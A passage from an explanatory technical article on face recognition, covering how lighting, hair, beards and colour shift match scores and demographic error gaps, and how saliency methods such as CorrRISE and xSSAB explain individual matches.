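The researchers applied this to five networks, using photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA. Most of the 40 attributes affected the distances more than chance would explain, but none split the embeddings into separate groups. Attributes that rarely change between photographs of one person, such as baldness, generally had larger effects than changeable ones such as smiling. The rank correlation between an attribute's variability and its effect ranged from −0.57 to −0.66.

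This result is closer to the match decision than a probe result is, because the system also compares distances, but it is still only a correlation. Bald people are more likely to be older men, and the test doesn't separate baldness from age or sex. It also doesn't distinguish lasting features from circumstances, since a hat that someone wears in every photograph in the dataset counts as constant too.

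For changes within one person's photographs, Leroy and colleagues devised a second measure, which they call invariance energy. An image generator or simple editing software changes one attribute by a small step, for instance by making the hair slightly darker, and the embedding $e$ moves a little. Let $v(e)$ be the direction of this movement, drawn as an arrow of length 1. The energy is

$$E = \text{average of } \left[1 - v(e)\cdot v(e')\right]$$

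over pairs of nearby embeddings $e$ and $e'$ of the same person. If darker hair moves all the embeddings in the same direction, the energy is 0. If the directions are perpendicular on average, it is 1, and the highest possible value is 2. The researchers expect a network that has learned to ignore an attribute to squeeze its variations together in a disorderly way, so they take a high energy as a sign of invariance.

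One study used 40 artificial people to measure how sensitive FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace are to eight attributes. All three networks were most invariant to low-level properties such as contrast and illumination, and most sensitive to head angle and age. FaceNet was more sensitive than the other two throughout, and AdaFace was slightly more sensitive than ArcFace to hair colour. As a check, the researchers trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on pictures in which only one attribute varied. Each attribute's energy rose more after training on that attribute than after training on any other.

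The measure ignores how far the embedding moves. Suppose darker hair shifts every embedding by 0.001 in the same direction, while stronger light shifts each one by 0.2 in unrelated directions. The energy is 0 for hair and about 1 for light, so the network counts as sensitive to hair and much more invariant to light, even though the light can change the scores far more. The high energy for illumination therefore doesn't mean that lighting has little effect on matches.

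### Why single numbers seldom have a meaning

Training gives a network no reason to use one number in an embedding for glasses and another for head angle, though this would make such cues easier to find. The score depends only on the angles between embeddings, and rotating all the embeddings together does not change these angles.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for glasses and the second for a beard. Someone with only glasses has the embedding (1, 0), and someone with only a beard has (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The angle between them is still 90 degrees and every score is unchanged, but each number now depends on both glasses and beard.

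The rotation a network learns is largely an accident of training. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two separately trained networks with the same design produce radically different embeddings of the same face. Its own experiments show that simple linear maps can translate embeddings between different models well enough to identify many people.

In 2020, Parde and colleagues found this mixing in a real network. All 512 numbers helped tell people apart, 71.5% also differed measurably between men and women, and 54.7% differed between head angles. No number was specialised for one of these properties. The 2016 study had found that the effect of head angle depended more on the person than on the number. For George W. Bush, 97.5% of the 320 numbers showed no clear difference between frontal and profile photographs, compared with about 55% for one other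 person.

An embedding may also record more properties than it has numbers. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks can store more features than they have dimensions because only a few features are active for any one input. Several features would then have to share each number.

Researchers look for meaningful directions in the embedding space, each of which combines many of the embedding's numbers. *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, by Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, presents three techniques for finding them. Rot, Peer and colleagues (2025) published FaceMINT, a software library for analysing the inside of face recognition networks.

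In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) used a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each face embedding as a combination of about 32 directions from a set of 8,192. To find a direction for baldness, they looked for one that was active in photographs that CLIP rated as showing bald people and inactive in photographs of people with thick hair. They then added this direction to other embeddings and turned the results into pictures, which CLIP rated as balder.

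They also tested whether such changes affect matching. For each pair, they added a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ to one of the two embeddings, where $\alpha = 1$ means the added vector is as long as the embedding. Even at that strength, no direction raised the false non-match rate by more than 0.50 percentage points, at a threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. These directions are readable, but adding them hardly disturbs genuine matches on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a fairly easy benchmark.

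A shortcut that causes false matches works differently, because both photographs contain the cue. Take two strangers whose embeddings are perpendicular to each other and to $d$, so that their score is 0. If the same cue shifts both embeddings along $d$, the score becomes

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

This is 0.04 for $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.50 for $\alpha = 1$. Todorov and colleagues didn't measure false matches after such a shared shift. At $\alpha = 0.4$, their generated faces already scored as clearly balder on CLIP, and the shared cue alone would take two strangers more than halfway to the threshold of 0.23 that Estrada-Real and colleagues used for AdaFace.

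## How do lighting, hair and beards change match scores?

Researchers have sorted large numbers of photographs by lighting or hair to measure how much similarity in either changes match scores. Many used MORPH, a collection of police booking photographs with fairly even indoor light and a plain grey background. The usual version has 127,319 images of about 26,000 people, whom the dataset labels as male or female and as African-American or Caucasian. Because pose and background hardly vary, the effects of light and hair are easier to isolate than in photographs from the web.

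### Strangers in equally dark or equally bright photographs

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of the skin alone, because a beard or a grey wall would distort an average over the whole picture. Their software labels each pixel as skin, hair, lips and so on. They leave out the eyes, eyebrows and lips, the nose, which often has shiny spots, and everything below the nose, where men may have beards. The face skin brightness is the average grey value of the $N$ pixels that remain:

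$$\text{FSB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(h,w)\,\in\,\text{skin}} \text{grey}(h,w)$$

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The researchers called the darkest 5% of photographs strongly under-exposed and the next-darkest 10% under-exposed. They called the brightest 5% strongly over-exposed and the next-brightest 10% over-exposed. The remaining 70% formed the middle category.

They then used ArcFace and a commercial system to compare impostor pairs, which are pairs of photographs of different people. Each system had one threshold for everybody, at which about 1 in 10,000 impostor pairs of Caucasian men matched. The table shows ArcFace's false matches per million impostor pairs.

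| Group | Both of middle brightness | Both strongly over- or under-exposed | One under-exposed, one over-exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 96 | 255 (over) | 52 |
| Caucasian women | 359 | 1,014 (over) | too few pairs |
| African-American men | 374 | 462 (under) | 168 |
| African-American women | 3,273 | 5,188 (under) | 1,362 |

The commercial system showed a similar pattern. For Caucasian men, its rate rose from 96 to 166 per million when both photographs were strongly over-exposed, and fell to 19 when one was dark and the other bright.

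Wu, Albiero and colleagues attribute the extra false matches to lost detail. To measure detail, they calculate how much the brightness varies across a person's skin:

$$\text{BIM} = \sum_i |B_i - \bar{B}|\,P(B_i)$$

Here $P(B_i)$ is the share of skin pixels with brightness $B_i$, and $\bar{B}$ is the average brightness. If half the pixels have a brightness of 120 and half 200, the average is 160 and the metric is 40. If strong light raises these values to 235 and 255, the metric falls to 10, and the shading that showed the shape of the cheeks almost disappears. For African-American men, the metric averaged about 35 in the middle category and 24 in strongly under-exposed photographs.

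### Lost detail and a shared cue

A network uses a shortcut if it treats the darkness of two photographs as evidence that they show the same person. It isn't using a shortcut if it confuses two faces because the photographs show too little of them, since any method, including a careful human examiner, would do worse on such photographs. Both explanations predict more false matches between dark photographs, but they predict different results for other pairs.

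| | Strangers, both dark | One person, both dark | Strangers, one dark and one bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if detail is lost | Higher | Lower | No lower |
| Score if brightness is a cue | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Result for African-American men | Higher | Lower | Lower |

Neither explanation fits all three results. Two dark photographs of one person score lower than two well-exposed ones, so the loss of detail outweighs any benefit from shared darkness. But lost detail alone does not explain why a dark and a bright photograph of two strangers score lower than two well-exposed ones. The embeddings apparently also respond to brightness, or to something that goes with it.

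Part of that response may be legitimate, because skin brightness depends on the person as well as the lighting. A dark and a bright photograph may show two people whose skin really is different. In one example from the study, two strangers scored 0.005 in photographs of normal brightness, and 0.339 in other photographs of the same two people that were both under-exposed. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such large changes are.

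### How much of the gap between groups comes from brightness?

Average skin brightness in MORPH is about 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. To find the best exposure, Wu, Albiero and colleagues used a measure called d′, which compares the distance between two sets of scores with their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

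Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two sets, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. A large d′ between genuine and impostor scores means the system separates them well. In all four groups, d′ was generally highest at a brightness of about 160 to 205. About 60% of the Caucasian photographs fall in this range, but only 24% of those of African-American men and 28% of those of African-American women. The researchers therefore recommend adjusting the light for each person when taking identity photographs.

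This should help, but judging by the study's figures, exposure appears to explain little of the gap in false matches. Even when both photographs had middle brightness, ArcFace's false match rate for African-American women was 34 times that for Caucasian men. Strong under-exposure in both photographs raised the women's rate by only another 59%. Pairs with different brightness offset the dark pairs, so the average rate over all 306 million pairs of African-American women in the published figures is about 3,270 per million, practically the same as for middle brightness alone. The middle category is wide, and the African-American photographs in it are probably still darker on average, but the effects in the table are far too small to produce a 34-fold gap.

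The gap also depends on the system. With the commercial system, African-American women had 2.7 times the false match rate of Caucasian men, while African-American men had a lower rate than Caucasian men. False match rates at a shared threshold can also be an incomplete measure of accuracy. ArcFace separated genuine from impostor pairs better for African-American men (d′ of 9.9) than for Caucasian men (8.9), although it made more false matches among African-American men at the shared threshold.

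Exposure seems to matter more for missed matches. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared genuine pairs of women in MORPH and found lower scores for Caucasian than for African-American women, which makes missed matches more likely for Caucasian women. They then selected equal numbers of pairs from each group in which the two photographs had similar brightness. With the 1,000 best-matched pairs from each group, whose typical skin brightness differed by half a grey level, the gap between the two groups' scores, measured by d′, fell by 46.8%.

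The researchers also looked at how brightness was distributed across the skin. In many photographs of Caucasian women, the distribution had only one peak, usually close to white. When they excluded photographs with a single peak and required at least one photograph in each pair to have several peaks, the gap fell by 57.6%. The average score rose by 4.7% for Caucasian women and 1.3% for African-American women, so the gap narrowed without making either group's scores worse. But some of the improvement could come from other similarities between photographs with similar exposure, which the police may, for example, have taken closer together in time.

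Balancing image conditions hasn't removed every difference in accuracy between demographic groups. In a conference poster, Haiyu Wu presented BA-test, a test set better balanced on factors known to affect accuracy. Current models still did worst on Asian women and best on White men. *Frequency Matters* (2025) looks for causes in the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image.

### Face recognition networks hardly use colour

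The bluish studio light in the newsreader's photographs changes their colour more than their brightness. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, in *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (2024), tested whether face recognition networks use colour at all. They gave a network trained on colour photographs the MORPH pairs in both colour and greyscale. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97.

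They also trained new networks on about 4 million web photographs, once in colour and once in greyscale, and tested them all on mostly colour photographs. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 97.43% for the ArcFace network trained in colour and 97.33% for the one trained in greyscale. Some of the "colour" training images were black and white, which might have taught the first network to ignore colour, so the researchers removed those images. The result was nearly the same, at 97.38% and 97.34%.

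One reason may be that colour varies too much between photographs of the same person. The researchers chose four people with very different skin tones and calculated the average skin colour in each of 50 photographs per person. For about a third of the photographs, the closest match in average colour showed a different person. With more people, or people of similar skin tone, colour would be even less useful.

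Given these results, a colour tint probably doesn't cause many false matches in networks trained on web photographs. It could still affect individual pairs, because a correlation of 0.97 leaves about 6% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. The researchers acknowledge that colour might also matter more if every training photograph came from the same controlled setting. The study shows that the accuracy differences between groups don't depend on having colour in the images, but networks could still be using how light or dark a person's skin appears, because greyscale pictures still contain brightness.

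### Hair hides more of women's faces

Face recognition systems usually make more errors on women than on men, both by matching photographs of different people and by failing to match photographs of the same person. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women still show this gap, so researchers have also looked for causes in the test photographs, beyond the common explanation that the training data contain fewer women.

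In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted how many pixels in each crop showed the face. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces are smaller on average. In MORPH, the face typically filled about 25% to 45% of the crop for women and 45% to 70% for men.

The researchers then made the visible face area as equal as they could. They blacked out the parts of the crop that showed the face in fewer than 10% of the women's photographs, and did the same to the men's. They matched each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This gave 4,730 photographs of each sex in the Caucasian group and 12,383 in the African-American group.

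On these photographs, the systems missed no more genuine pairs of women than of men, and sometimes slightly fewer. In a third dataset, of Asian celebrities from the web, women's miss rate remained higher but moved closer to men's. When the researchers also balanced the number of photographs with make-up, the Caucasian women's results improved further and the gap among the celebrities shrank again. Much of the original gap in missed matches therefore came about because a network can't compare parts of a face that hair covers.

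The gap in false matches remained. To investigate it, Albiero and colleagues took one photograph of each person and repeatedly merged the closest embeddings into clusters. In MORPH, women's embeddings merged at shorter distances than men's. They concluded that two different women look more alike than two different men, and suggested that the size and shape of women's faces might be the reason.

This conclusion needs more evidence, because the distances came from the same kind of embeddings that produced the false matches. The clusters would look the same if women's faces varied as much as men's but the network encoded the differences less well. The pattern also didn't hold for Asian women in the celebrity dataset when the network was trained on equal numbers of men and women. They had slightly fewer false matches than the men, and the order in the cluster test also reversed slightly.

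### What happens when hairstyles are equalised

Albiero and colleagues equalised the visible face but did not remove the men with beards. Men can differ from each other in beards and baldness, in ways that women mostly don't. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found that photographs of a bald man and a man with hair get lower match scores, on average, than photographs of two bald men or two men with hair. The same is true when a bearded man is paired with a clean-shaven one. In the MORPH dataset, their software detected facial hair in 70% of the photographs of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African-American men.

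They removed photographs showing baldness or facial hair, then paired each remaining photograph of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the crop. The table shows d′ between women's and men's scores, so here a smaller number means a smaller gap. The network is ArcFace. The "university photographs" are a separate set showing Caucasian volunteers.

| Photographs | Impostor scores, before | Impostor scores, after | Genuine scores, before | Genuine scores, after |
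|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Caucasian | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| MORPH, African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| University photographs | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

The gap in genuine scores seems to disappear entirely, but this result is less certain. Only 684 photographs of 481 Caucasian women remained after balancing, for instance, so there were few pairs of the same woman. The researchers checked their results against 1,000 random subsets of equal size. For Caucasians, the gap in genuine scores averaged 0.402 in these subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.252, so a gap as low as 0.004 isn't very surprising. The result for African-American impostor pairs is much stronger. Their gap averaged 0.503 in the random subsets, with a standard deviation of only 0.019, so chance can't explain a gap of 0.129.

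For Caucasian impostor pairs in MORPH, hair explains much less of the gap, which fell by only about a quarter with ArcFace and by 61% with a network trained on equal numbers of men and women. A smaller d′ also doesn't show whether women's scores got better or men's got worse. Differences in beards had helped the system tell men apart, so removing beards may close some of the gap by making men's scores worse.

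*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases* examined 47 attributes and found that some, including accessories, hairstyles and hair colours, strongly affected accuracy. But *CounterFace* (2024) found that editing hair colour and similar outer features in synthetic faces barely increased missed matches in most systems. In real photographs, hair colour may correlate with other things that affect accuracy, such as age. Hairstyle is also one of many features that differ between women and men in photographs.

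Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, tried to deal with such overlaps by searching for combinations of attributes. They used 3.3 million photographs from the web, labelled for 40 attributes other than sex, age or ethnicity. For each combination, such as "no beard" and "no glasses", they kept only the pairs in which both photographs matched, and compared the error rates for women and men.

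Their fairness score is based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. For two groups with error rates $x_1$ and $x_2$, it simplifies to

$$G = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{x_1 + x_2}$$

If the system misses 2% of men's genuine pairs and 3% of women's, G is 0.2. The researchers take a weighted average of G for false matches and G for missed matches, and subtract it from 1, so that a score of 1 means equal error rates. Forty attributes that can each be present, absent or ignored give about 12 billion billion combinations, so their algorithm adds one attribute at a time and continues only from the most promising combinations. They also group correlated attributes, because many, such as lipstick and heavy make-up, nearly always occur together.

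The gap vanished when women and men shared a small number of relevant attributes. Kurz and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from social norms of appearance, not biology. Social norms are a plausible explanation for make-up and hairstyles, but the labels also include beards and square faces, which depend partly on biology, so equalising them can't separate the two causes. Kurz and colleagues also searched for combinations with a small gap, and with so many candidates some will have one by chance. They partly address this by reporting how each score compares with those of other combinations.

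### Similar beards raise scores

Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, measured the size of a beard, not just whether there was one. They outlined facial hair by hand in 2,550 photographs and trained a network to do the same. Beard size is the share of the picture that the network marks as facial hair. Two annotators agreed on only 78% of the combined area they had marked, so the measure is rough for short beards and poor photographs.

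For men in the MORPH dataset, ArcFace and AdaFace scores for genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) fell as the difference in beard size grew. For Caucasian men, the average score was 0.67 when one photograph showed a clean-shaven face and the other a large beard, and 0.74 when both showed a very large beard. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) also found that scores were lower when beard area differed more, and that the effect was larger for genuine pairs than for impostor pairs (photographs of two different people).

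A shared beard greatly increased false matches among impostor pairs. Ozturk and colleagues first set one threshold for each group of men so that about 100 in a million impostor pairs would match overall. They then tried a separate threshold for each of three kinds of pair, aiming for the same rate. They chose all thresholds using half of the men and tested them on the other half. The table shows false matches per million impostor pairs, averaged over five random splits of the men.

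| Pair | African-American, one threshold | African-American, separate thresholds | Caucasian, one threshold | Caucasian, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 255 | 97 | 128 | 103 |
| One clean-shaven, one large beard | 33 | 104 | 39 | 101 |
| Both with very large beards | 361 | 96 | 1,001 | 121 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 10.8 | 1.8 | 25.9 | 1.3 |

The bottom row averages the ratios from each division, so it can differ from the ratio of the averages above it. The 1.8 is less certain than the other ratios because the researchers had to leave out two of the five divisions, each of which produced no false matches for at least one kind of pair.

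A single threshold is too lenient when both photographs show large beards and too strict when one face is bearded and the other shaven. Using separate thresholds for these cases compensates for this without changing the network or its scores. However, the system has to measure the beards in every comparison, and its owner has to know beforehand that beards matter, so this method can't correct for a cue that nobody has thought to measure.

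A beard hides the chin and often the mouth, so some of the false matches between bearded men could come from lost information. But a shared beard also seems to count as evidence of identity and to make up for the hidden chin. Two very dark photographs of one person score lower than two well-exposed ones, whereas two photographs of a man with a very large beard score about as high as two of a clean-shaven man, or higher. Wu, Tian and colleagues minimised differences in exposure in their beard test, so lighting is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy they found.

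### Does suppressing hair reveal a shortcut?

Sorting photographs by hair shows how scores vary, but not how a network would perform without information about hair. Dias and colleagues, who had distinguished people using only hair labels, tried to train such a network with a method called gradient reversal.

Training normally lowers the loss by following the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect it. For gradient reversal, the researchers attach a small classifier that tries to predict hair labels from the embedding. The classifier learns as usual, but the network's settings move in the direction that makes the classifier's task harder. With $\theta$ for the network's settings, $\varphi$ for the classifier's, and a step size $\eta$, the updates are

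$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{hair}}}{\partial \varphi}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{id}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{hair}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

$L_{\text{id}}$ is the usual loss for recognising people, $L_{\text{hair}}$ is the classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the suppression. The minus sign inside the bracket reverses the classifier's gradient. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.3 for bald people and 0.1 for everyone else. The classifier learns to use this difference, and the reversed gradient then pushes the two values together until the classifier can no longer use the number to tell who is bald.

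Dias and colleagues trained networks on about 252,000 photographs. They grouped 19 attributes into hair, accessories, and the eye, mouth and nose regions. A network could learn either to predict a group's attributes, which encourages it to keep that information, or to suppress them. The accuracies are averages over five tests, most of which compare photographs taken years apart.

| Extra training task | Average accuracy |
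|---|---|
| None | 84.13% |
| Predict hair | 84.52% |
| Predict eyes, mouth and nose | 84.66% |
| Predict eyes, mouth and nose, suppress accessories | 84.74% |
| Predict eyes, mouth and nose, suppress hair | 84.04% |

Suppressing hair lowered accuracy from 84.66% to 84.04%, while suppressing accessories raised it slightly. The researchers call the drop large and conclude that the network relied on hair, probably because of correlations between hair and identity in the dataset.

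The evidence for this is weak. The drop is only 0.62 percentage points, and the researchers give no error bars or repeated training runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance. About two thirds of the net drop comes from a single test that compares photographs of children, where accuracy fell from 80.50% to 78.35%. Accuracy rose slightly on another test. Compared with the network that had no extra task, accuracy is just 0.09 points lower.

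Even a reliable drop in accuracy would have other possible explanations. The hair labels include baldness, grey hair and blond hair, which are also related to age, sex and ancestry. To stop the classifier from predicting these labels, the network may have to discard some information about those traits, which would lower accuracy even if it had never used hair to match people. A drop would also show only that the lost information was useful on the tests, not that it was spurious.

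Hair labels alone gave 79.81% accuracy on pairs, against 50% by chance, but labels for the eye region gave 77.32%, the nose 75.55%, the mouth 75.26% and accessories 75.07%. The accessories result is surprisingly high because that group has only two labels, for hats and earrings. A likely reason is that earrings, like lipstick in the mouth group, mostly indicate a person's sex. If half the people are women, two strangers have the same sex half of the time. A classifier that accepts every same-sex pair will then be right about all genuine pairs and half of the impostor pairs, which gives 75% accuracy. Dias and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, hair labels add only about five points to the accuracy that sex alone would provide.

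The network was also much weaker than current ones. Before any extra training task was added, it scored 86.58% on CALFW, a benchmark of photographs taken at different ages. The colour-trained ArcFace network of Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, trained on far more photographs, scored 96.15%. A weak network may depend more on hair because it has learned less about the rest of the face, so the result might not apply to a stronger one.

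A more informative test would separate genuine pairs in which the person's hair stayed the same from those in which it changed, and impostor pairs with similar hair from those with different hair. If the network used hair as a shortcut, suppressing hair should improve accuracy on genuine pairs with changed hair and impostor pairs with similar hair, and reduce it on the others. These effects could largely cancel out in an average, so the network might depend considerably on hair even if the average changes by only 0.62 points.

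## How do explanation methods show what a match depended on?

Explanation methods try to find what mattered for a particular match, usually by producing a saliency map, a picture that marks the image regions that most affected the score. Someone judging that match needs to know this, because sorting photographs by beard size or brightness shows only how these cues shift scores on average.

### Why a match needs its own methods

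Researchers first made saliency maps for classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "dog" and "cat". A classifier outputs a number for each class, so a map can show which pixels raised the number for "dog". A face recognition system at a passport gate produces only a similarity score for two images. It has no output number for the traveller, who was probably not in its training data.

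The importance of a region in one photograph also depends on the other photograph. A scar on the chin may be a face's most distinctive feature, but it can't explain a match with a photograph in which a scarf covers the chin. Every pair therefore needs its own maps. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi add in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* that a map should mark the regions the network treats as similar when it declares a match, and those it treats as dissimilar when it rejects one. Several earlier methods could only mark the similar regions.

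### Hiding parts of the face at random

Lu and colleagues' own method, CorrRISE, covers parts of a photograph and records how the score changes. To explain the comparison of images A and B, it generates 500 masks, each with ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels in random places. Each square darkens whatever lies under it by a random amount. The method applies every mask to A, compares the result with the unmasked B, and so obtains 500 scores. It then calculates, for each pixel, how closely the pixel's visibility goes together with the score:

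$$S_A(i,j) = \text{corr}_k\left(M_k(i,j),\, s_k\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad s_k = \cos\left(f(A \odot M_k),\, f(B)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the recognition network, $M_k(i,j)$ is the visibility of pixel $(i,j)$ under mask $k$, from 0 for black to 1 for untouched, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication of image and mask. The map marks a pixel as similar if the correlation is positive, meaning the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, and as dissimilar if the correlation is negative. The method then does the same with the masks on B.

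The method never masks both images at once, because a network tends to treat the same black squares in both photographs as a shared cue and match two different people.

A small invented case shows what such a map measures. Suppose a photograph has only four regions and each mask leaves two of them visible. The six possible masks give these scores:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Eyes and hair | 0.5 |
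| Eyes and mouth | 0.4 |
| Eyes and background | 0.3 |
| Hair and mouth | 0.3 |
| Hair and background | 0.2 |
| Mouth and background | 0.1 |

For each region, we can compare the three masks that show it with the three that hide it.

| Region | Mean score when visible | Mean score when hidden | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.77 |
| Hair | 0.33 | 0.27 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
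| Mouth | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Background | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.77 |

It looks as if the background lowers the score as much as the eyes raise it. But the six scores follow a simple additive rule in which the eyes contribute 0.3, the hair 0.2, the mouth 0.1 and the background nothing. The background comes out negative because every mask that shows it has room for only one useful region. With $c_r$ for the contribution of region $r$, the difference in the table is

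$$\Delta_r = c_r - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{q\neq r} c_q$$

which is the region's contribution minus the average contribution of the other three. For the mouth, this is 0.1 − 0.5/3 = −0.07, although the mouth actually raises the score. The map ranks the four regions correctly, but it doesn't measure what they contribute. The correlations also say nothing about size. If every score in the example were ten times smaller, the last column would stay the same.

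CorrRISE's masks are less rigid because the squares can overlap and the hidden area varies. But there are always ten squares, so each one on the background still means one fewer on the face, and we should expect a weaker version of the same bias. This may be one reason the method often marks the background as dissimilar, which Lu and colleagues noticed in their own examples. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) criticise it for marking backgrounds that don't influence the embedding. But a background that differs between two photographs could also lower their score, and the map would look the same whether or not it did.

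Masking needs no access to the network itself, so anyone who can submit altered photographs to a system and read the scores can use it, even on a commercial product. However, it requires 1,000 masked images per pair. Lu and colleagues used the method on two false matches between people who look alike. The maps marked the nose and mouth as similar and showed no strongly dissimilar region. As a check, they applied the method to a network with random settings, and the maps became meaningless, as they should.

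### The deletion and insertion tests

To compare saliency maps, researchers check how well they rank the pixels. For the deletion test, they hide the most salient pixels in all the test images, a few per cent at a time, and measure the system's accuracy at each step. For the insertion test, they start with blank images and add the most salient pixels first. With $p$ for the share of pixels hidden or added, the two results are the areas under the accuracy curves:

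$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 \text{Acc}_{\text{hidden}}(p)\,dp \qquad\qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 \text{Acc}_{\text{added}}(p)\,dp$$

A good map has a low deletion score, because accuracy collapses once the important pixels are removed, and a high insertion score. Suppose that with one map, a system accepts 100%, 40%, 10%, 0% and 0% of genuine pairs when 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels are deleted. The area under this curve is 25%. With another map, the shares might be 100%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 0%, which gives an area of 55%. The first map has the better deletion score because its ranking led to the important pixels being removed sooner.

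On genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, CorrRISE scored 23.3% on deletion and 85.7% on insertion. The closest competitor, an earlier masking method called MinPlus, scored 30.0% and 85.2%. Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers that Lu and colleagues adapted to faces, scored 50.7% and 65.0%.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map can do well without measuring contributions correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a good score means the explanation is faithful. The results also depend on details of the test. The masking method xFace had a deletion score of 35.2% on this benchmark in Lu and colleagues' first study and 25.7% in their second. In the second study they blurred all the maps before testing them, which probably accounts for much of the change.

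### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A gradient shows how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Computing gradients requires access to the network's internal settings, but it doesn't require hundreds of masked images, because one pass backwards through the network gives the gradient for every pixel.

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduces xSSAB, a method that divides the similarity score into evidence for and against a match. When two embeddings $x$ and $y$ have length 1, their cosine is the sum of 512 products $a_n = x_n y_n$. If all products were equal, each would have to reach $t/512$ for the sum to reach the threshold $t$. xSSAB therefore counts a product as evidence for the match if $a_n \geq t/512$, and otherwise as evidence against it. It computes one gradient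 map for the products in favour and one for those against, ignores the signs of the gradients, and subtracts the second map from the first.

In the three-dimensional example, the passport photograph is a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the airport picture is b = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Multiplying their matching coordinates gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0. A threshold of 0.5, divided equally among the three dimensions, is about 0.167 per dimension. The first two products exceed this share and support the match, while the third falls below it and counts against the match.

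A weakness of this division is that it depends on the rotation a network happens to learn for its embeddings. Another rotation turns a into (1, 0, 0) and b into (0.96, 0.28, 0). The score is still 0.96, but the products are now 0.96, 0 and 0, so one counts for the match and two count against it. Two networks that give identical scores to all pairs could therefore receive different maps.

To test the method, Huber and colleagues planted misleading evidence in photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. In each genuine pair, they pasted 27 small squares from a stranger's photograph into one of the images. In each impostor pair, they copied the squares from one image of the pair into the other. ArcFace's error rates rose from 0.5% to 66.0% for false matches and 60.6% for false non-matches. The researchers then restored the original pixels, 5% at a time, starting with those highlighted on a map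 as responsible for the decision. The faster the errors fell, the more accurately the map had located the planted squares. The table shows the area under the error curve for ArcFace, where lower is better.

| Order of restoring pixels | False matches | False non-matches | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| xFace (masking, three versions) | 4.58 to 6.86 | 5.31 to 7.83 | about 12 seconds |
| xSSAB (gradients) | 8.34 | 12.64 | 0.24 seconds |
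| Random | 12.96 | 17.01 | none |

The gradient method, xSSAB, beats random guessing, but the masking method, xFace, finds the squares considerably sooner. xFace needs 2,260 runs of the network for one map, whereas xSSAB needs one forward and one backward pass per image. A 12-second wait is hardly a problem for someone checking a single disputed match, so xSSAB's speed is a weak reason to prefer it there. Its speed matters more if a system has to explain every decision at a busy gate.

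The researchers behind CorrRISE also developed a gradient method, FGGB. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, point out that the gradient of a whole score can fluctuate sharply or vanish, which makes maps noisy. They compute a separate gradient map $G_k$ for each of the $N = 512$ numbers in the embedding of image A, and scale every map to the same overall strength, which gives $\tilde{G}_k$. They then add up the maps:

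$$S_A = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \tilde{G}_k\left(w_k - \frac{t}{N}\right)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of the cosine that comes from the k-th number, the same quantity as $a_n$ above. Positive values of $S_A$ mark similar regions and negative values dissimilar ones. FGGB also treats the 512 numbers one by one, so its maps depend on the accidental rotation.

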